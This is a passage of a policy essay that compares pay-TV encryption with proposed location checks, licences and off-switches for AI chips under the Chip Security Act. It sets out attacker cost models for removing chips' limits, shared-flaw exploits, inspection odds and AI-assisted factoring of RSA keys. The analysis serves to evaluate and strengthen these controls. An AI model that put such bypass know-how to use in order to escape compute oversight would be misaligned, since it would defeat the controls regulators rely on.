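The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, the bill seemed likely to become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

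The defence bill was still unfinished in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the version the full House passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In mid-November senators were still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

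The draft described in that account would let companies show where their chips are through inspections, their own written statements or timed signals from the chips. Only the signals would need anything like the pay-TV technology, so a company could comply without it by using an inspector and a list of serial numbers.

Location checks can't show who is using a chip. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said Chinese developers had reportedly been using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand remotely, over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department had issued rules against such remote access in November. They require a licence to export advanced chips to those three countries, as well as to Indonesia and Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence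 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia introduced a free tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and uses cryptography to check that they are genuine and unaltered. It estimates the chips' location from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

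On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States. Their customers' chips would then have identity and location records that the Commerce Department could audit. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its staff would keep visiting customers to check deliveries. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Huang was due to face questions in Congress the next day, which probably affected the timing.

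The announcement makes it harder to argue that location checks are impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. He said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster had an interest in saying this, but Nvidia made its own tool compulsory two weeks later, which is consistent with his account.

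Checking the chips of customers who cooperate is much easier than catching those who don't, because a smuggler can choose not to run the software. The missing chip would leave a gap in the records, which might help an inspector decide where to look but wouldn't stop anyone from using the chip. Fleet Intelligence is therefore good evidence that a company can collect location data on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that the data would withstand a determined attempt to fake it.

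### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia's best-known objection to building controls into chips is the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip, and a kill switch lets someone disable the chip remotely.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill rules out kill switches and geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places). In *The Chip Security Act*, the Fund quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is a good answer to the claim that the bill would force companies to install a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid them from installing one voluntarily.

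The objection applies much more strongly to licences and flexHEG. Whoever issues licences can stop a chip by withholding one, and whoever controls flexHEG's compulsory updates has the same power. Supporters would say this is the purpose of the design, and Petrie and colleagues suggest ways to share the power among several states. But a foreign customer might reasonably hesitate to build a data centre that another government could switch off. Congress may soon have to consider this objection, because Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with the licence checked before a chip can connect.

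Critics also worry about accidental weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could endanger the systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. Attackers reached the keys in STMicroelectronics' faulty receiver chips using only software, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. A location check adds both software that answers messages from outside and a secret key that somebody may try to steal.

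The risk added by location checks depends on the method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill requires no particular technology, that companies rather than the government would do the checking, and that sites without an internet connection could use inspections instead. It says a software update could locate chips to within about 50 miles. That would avoid a long wait for new hardware, but the software could be no more secure than the keys and start-up checks already on the chips.

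Some industry groups also fear that tracking would cost American companies sales abroad, but a group of companies disputed this in a June 2026 letter backing the bill, according to the NBC News story *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Some of those companies work on tracking and would probably gain customers from the law. Supporters argue that officials could approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia if they could tell where the chips ended up. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument but add that governments might need to be extremely confident in the checks before relaxing any controls.

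Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia for International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the November export rules were already adding time-consuming work for honest customers. He was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

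## Where AI chips differ from television receivers

A pirate can't watch a scrambled broadcast without obtaining the control word. The owner of an AI chip already has everything needed to use it, because the chip's arithmetic circuits are complete on delivery and the owner supplies the programs and data. A limit on the chip may therefore be only a check that runs before the computation, and an owner who disables the check has an unrestricted chip.

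### Withheld keys and bypassable checks

This argument assumes that the check is separate from the calculation. This is true of the licences O'Gara and colleagues describe, because an owner who bypasses the mechanism that slows the chip down can ignore the licence and the meter.

The best reply is to make useful work depend on a key that the owner lacks. Suppose a model multiplies an input x by a weight W. In the second line, E is the encrypted weight, K is the key and D means decryption:

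licence check: if the licence is valid, output = W × x

encrypted weight: output = D(K; E) × x

The first line still calculates correctly if its condition is removed, but the second has no condition to remove, and a chip that runs it without K produces nonsense.

Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting model weights in this way, but the encryption doesn't cover every model. Someone who trains a new model, or downloads a freely available one, already has readable weights. Encryption is therefore a good way to control who runs a given model, but it does little to limit training.

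Designers could instead withhold something the chip needs to do any work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers encrypting the chip's firmware with a key derived from its sealed enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. However, as with VideoCrypt's shared secret, an attacker would need to obtain the readable firmware only once to unlock all their chips, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

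Another approach is to use so many checks that disabling them all is impractical. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would check licences independently and control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

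Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that such small blocks have room for good protection against voltage attacks and information leaks through power use. The blocks would also share a design, so a mistake in how one checks licences would probably affect them all. There is little practical experience to test these concerns against, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that mechanisms for enforcing limits are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

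The key ladder is a good precedent for controlling where a model runs. Pay-TV's expiring keys are a weaker precedent for chip licences, because a receiver with an expired key lacks the information it needs to decrypt the broadcast, whereas a chip with an expired licence can still compute and is only blocked from doing so.

### What one successful attack yields

One leaked control word can serve any number of viewers, but removing the limits on one AI chip yields only that chip's computing power. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* draws a similar contrast between pay-TV cards, which often share a secret, and bank cards, where breaking one card exposes one account.

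The cost per unit for an attacker who wants N clones or N unrestricted chips is

F ÷ N + v

where F is the cost of working out the attack and v is the cost of repeating it. To compare the two cases, let F be $1 million, roughly Anderson's earlier figure for breaking a good smart card. The other figures are assumptions:

- A clone card costs $5 in parts.
- Opening an AI chip takes $5,000 of laboratory work and succeeds 80% of the time. A failure ruins a chip worth $30,000. Each success therefore costs 1.25 × $5,000 + 0.25 × $30,000 = $13,750.
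- If all the chips share a flaw that software can exploit, freeing each one costs $10.

| Cost per unit | 100 units | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone card | $10,005 | $105 | $15 |
| AI chip, opened individually | $23,750 | $13,850 | $13,760 |
| AI chip with a shared software flaw | $10,010 | $110 | $20 |

Developing an attack on an AI chip might cost far more than $1 million. But even a $100 million project would add only about $1,000 per chip if the attacker removed the limits from 100,000 chips.

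A viewer wouldn't pay $13,850 to watch television, but the owner of an AI chip might pay that to remove its limits. If the chip's work is worth $2 an hour, it earns $17,520 a year running continuously, enough to cover the cost of the attack in less than ten months. Ansari considers it economically implausible for anyone, even a state, to probe or alter thousands of chips individually. But at these assumed prices, removing the limits from 10,000 chips would cost about $139 million, which a state could afford. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

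A shared flaw removes most of the advantage. The table's last row is almost the same as its row for clone cards. Such flaws can reach customers, as they did in the STMicroelectronics receiver chips. Ansari is also more worried about someone planting a weakness during design or manufacture, since a planted weakness would affect a whole production run.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chips' designs. If five designs had equal shares of the market, a flaw in one would let people bypass the limits on a fifth of the chips. NDS varied its cards between operators for much the same reason. Varying the designs of AI chips is harder because Nvidia has a large share of the market.

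Model weights are an exception, because one leaked copy can supply everyone, as with a shared pay-TV key. Unlike a stolen control word, which expires within seconds, copied weights keep working because the developer cannot change them.

Giving each chip its own root key should work better for AI chip licences than it did for television, because AI chips have no equivalent of the control word, the common decryption key that pirates could share. Changing keys often would do little to protect model weights, since it can't make a stolen copy expire.

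### Stronger attackers with more to gain

Kuhn thought a profit of a million dollars was enough to make pirates attack any security chip. A pirate charging $20 a month would need about 4,200 customers to take in that much in a year. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, 34 AI chips are worth more than $1 million.

The attackers may also have far more resources than Jung Kwak, who offered a $250,000 reward for the Nagra 3 card's secrets. Petrie and Aarne think a state could assign hundreds of people to cheat secretly on a treaty, or thousands of technical experts if it broke the treaty openly. A state that helped design the chips could also introduce a subtle weakness.

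Large companies have money too, but they need to avoid being caught. Petrie and Aarne compare them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars cheat on emissions tests. The two expect a company to involve only a few trusted people, because a whistleblower could expose the scheme. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks instead of opening chips.

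The best evidence that hardware can withstand capable attackers comes from banking. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a sealed device that protects banks' keys. They found commands that made its banking software leak keys, but they never broke its hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four products on sale have the highest US government rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken them.

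Building such an enclosure for an AI chip would be harder. The chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while keeping out an attacker's tools. The enclosure would also have to resist attacks by states. The lack of a public break is weak evidence that it could, because intelligence agencies don't usually publish their successes.

Pay-TV's custom card chips are therefore a useful precedent for AI chip limits aimed at ordinary smugglers and companies, but a much weaker one for limits aimed at states, because Kwak's budget is little guide to what a state could do.

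### How long the limit has to last

One advantage of AI chips is that they go out of date quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for developing the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years and suggest that each new generation could fix known flaws, forcing attackers to start again.

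An AI chip that resisted attack for almost 66 months, as DirecTV's card reportedly did, could lose much of its usefulness for leading models before anyone broke its protections. But an older chip can still do less demanding work. Petrie and Aarne write that old chips would remain important for longer if the total supply of computing power grew more slowly.

New protections also take a long time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build them into all leading designs. Adding the time for older chips to become outdated gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that chips without such controls would remain a significant part of the world's computing power during the transition.

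AI chips have short useful lives, which makes it more encouraging that pay-TV's custom chips resisted cloning for years. However, pay-TV's practice of replacing cards is a poor precedent for AI chips. A broadcaster can make old cards useless by changing its signal, but an unrestricted AI chip needs no signal and keeps working after its replacement goes on sale.

### Connections and inspections

Satellite broadcasters usually couldn't get data back from their receivers. Anderson points out that a device needs much less physical protection if it goes online at least occasionally. A regulator could check a connected AI chip's identity remotely, notice when it stopped responding and refuse to renew its licence.

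Some data centres stay off the internet for security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that limits could still work there if the chips had to prove their compliance at regular intervals. Licences could also work offline, but *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) acknowledges that an owner could stockpile them and keep using the chips after the provider stopped issuing more.

Inspectors could also visit. Ansari argues that a chip needn't be impossible to tamper with if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, and compares this with international inspections of nuclear material. If a fraction f of a site's chips have been altered and inspectors examine n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is about

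1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300, always recognising an altered chip when they see one.

| Altered chips | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

Inspections therefore work well against an owner who needs to remove the limits from many chips, but badly against someone who opens a single chip to steal a model's weights. Inspectors must also know where the chips are and be allowed in, so they would not catch a smuggler with a secret data centre.

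The pay-TV precedent of cutting off individual devices applies more strongly to AI chips where regulators have access, because the right device is much easier to find. A smuggled chip that never connects is more like a satellite receiver, so enforcing its limits depends mostly on its built-in protection.

### How much failure is tolerable

Piracy costs a broadcaster money roughly in proportion to the number of viewers it loses. A broadcaster can tolerate losing 1% of its viewers, and may prefer that to paying for new receivers. Export controls can also be useful without being perfect, since each chip kept out of a restricted country reduces the computing power available there.

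But the chips that escape their limits might all go to one project. If 1% of a million chips escaped, the attacker would have 10,000. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train its V3 model, released in 2024. The most advanced models now need more, but a small percentage of chips can still provide a lot of computing power.

An agreement between rival states may tolerate even less cheating, because one side could gain an important advantage by cheating once. Petrie and Aarne argue that absolute security is unnecessary and that the aim should be to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors. That standard is reasonable for companies but less reassuring if a state believes its survival depends on winning.

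Designers also have to avoid punishing honest owners. If each chip's tamper sensor gave a false alarm once a century, a cluster of 16,000 chips would still have 160 false alarms a year, or one every two to three days. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model used that many chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, as Petrie and Aarne report, so a few more might be bearable. But if each false alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $4.8 million a year.

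Pay-TV operators could wait to see how bad piracy became before replacing cards or receivers. Their ability to recover from a breach is a good precedent for ordinary export controls, where a later repair still limits the damage. It is a weaker precedent for protecting model weights or enforcing a treaty, where the harm from one breach may be permanent.

### Cheaper attacks on fixed hardware

A chip's circuits stay the same after manufacture while attackers' tools improve. In 2001, Anderson advised on the design of a chip meant to resist every attack then known. About eight years later, his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov read the chip's encryption keys using a light sensor sold to amateur astronomers. Anderson also notes that attackers can rent equipment they could never afford to buy, including chip-editing machines that rent for about $100 an hour.

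Researchers have since extracted secrets from several kinds of server hardware designed to protect data even from the machine's operator. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks that use devices attached to the machine, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extraction using software alone. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. That helps against outsiders, but less so if the data centre's owner is trying to escape a limit.

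AI chips have some natural protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the chips' smaller parts, extra layers and complex packaging make it harder to find the right circuit to attack. But electron microscopes and chip-editing machines are getting cheaper.

AI could also reduce the cost of the skilled work. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two prime factors, because anyone who finds them can calculate the private key. The public record for factoring a standard RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when people using AI coding agents broke it twice.

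*New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, the company's AI model (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). He used idle graphics chips, according to Ivezic (2026), *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, according to Kovacs (2026), *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

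These results don't break the 2,048-bit keys in ETSI's 2017 design for television receivers, but they show the danger of fixing a key's length for many years. VideoCrypt's test for counterfeit cards used 512-bit numbers, which are far below the current factoring record.

Calculating a licence provider's private key would do the same damage as leaking it. Petrie's off-switch design uses a different kind of signature, which factoring would not break. But Ansari warns more generally that engineers may have to replace hardware if its built-in encryption becomes obsolete.

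The records are less direct evidence about attacks on the chips themselves. Factoring takes only software and computers, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Opening a chip also takes laboratory work, and mistakes can destroy the chip. Still, Anderson identified skilled reverse engineers as the scarce resource, and much of Gerlinsky's work on DigiCipher 2 consisted of analysing code and running experiments. AI agents that could do even part of this work would make a flaw shared by many chips easier to find.

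Designers can use the same agents to look for mistakes before manufacture. They can correct the firmware in chips they have already sold, but not the circuits. The limit can still last long enough if a chip loses value at least as fast as attacks get cheaper. If opening a chip costs $13,750 today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $1,700 in three years. If the value of the chip's remaining work also halves every year, the attack will be no more profitable than it is now.

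Pay-TV encryption had its best results when analysing a chip took more time and money than it does now. Its record is therefore weaker evidence for relying on custom circuits and permanent root keys in AI chips. Because attacks are now easier, there is a stronger case for following the pay-TV designs that let operators replace keys, and for using separate security cards that operators can replace when the circuits themselves fail.
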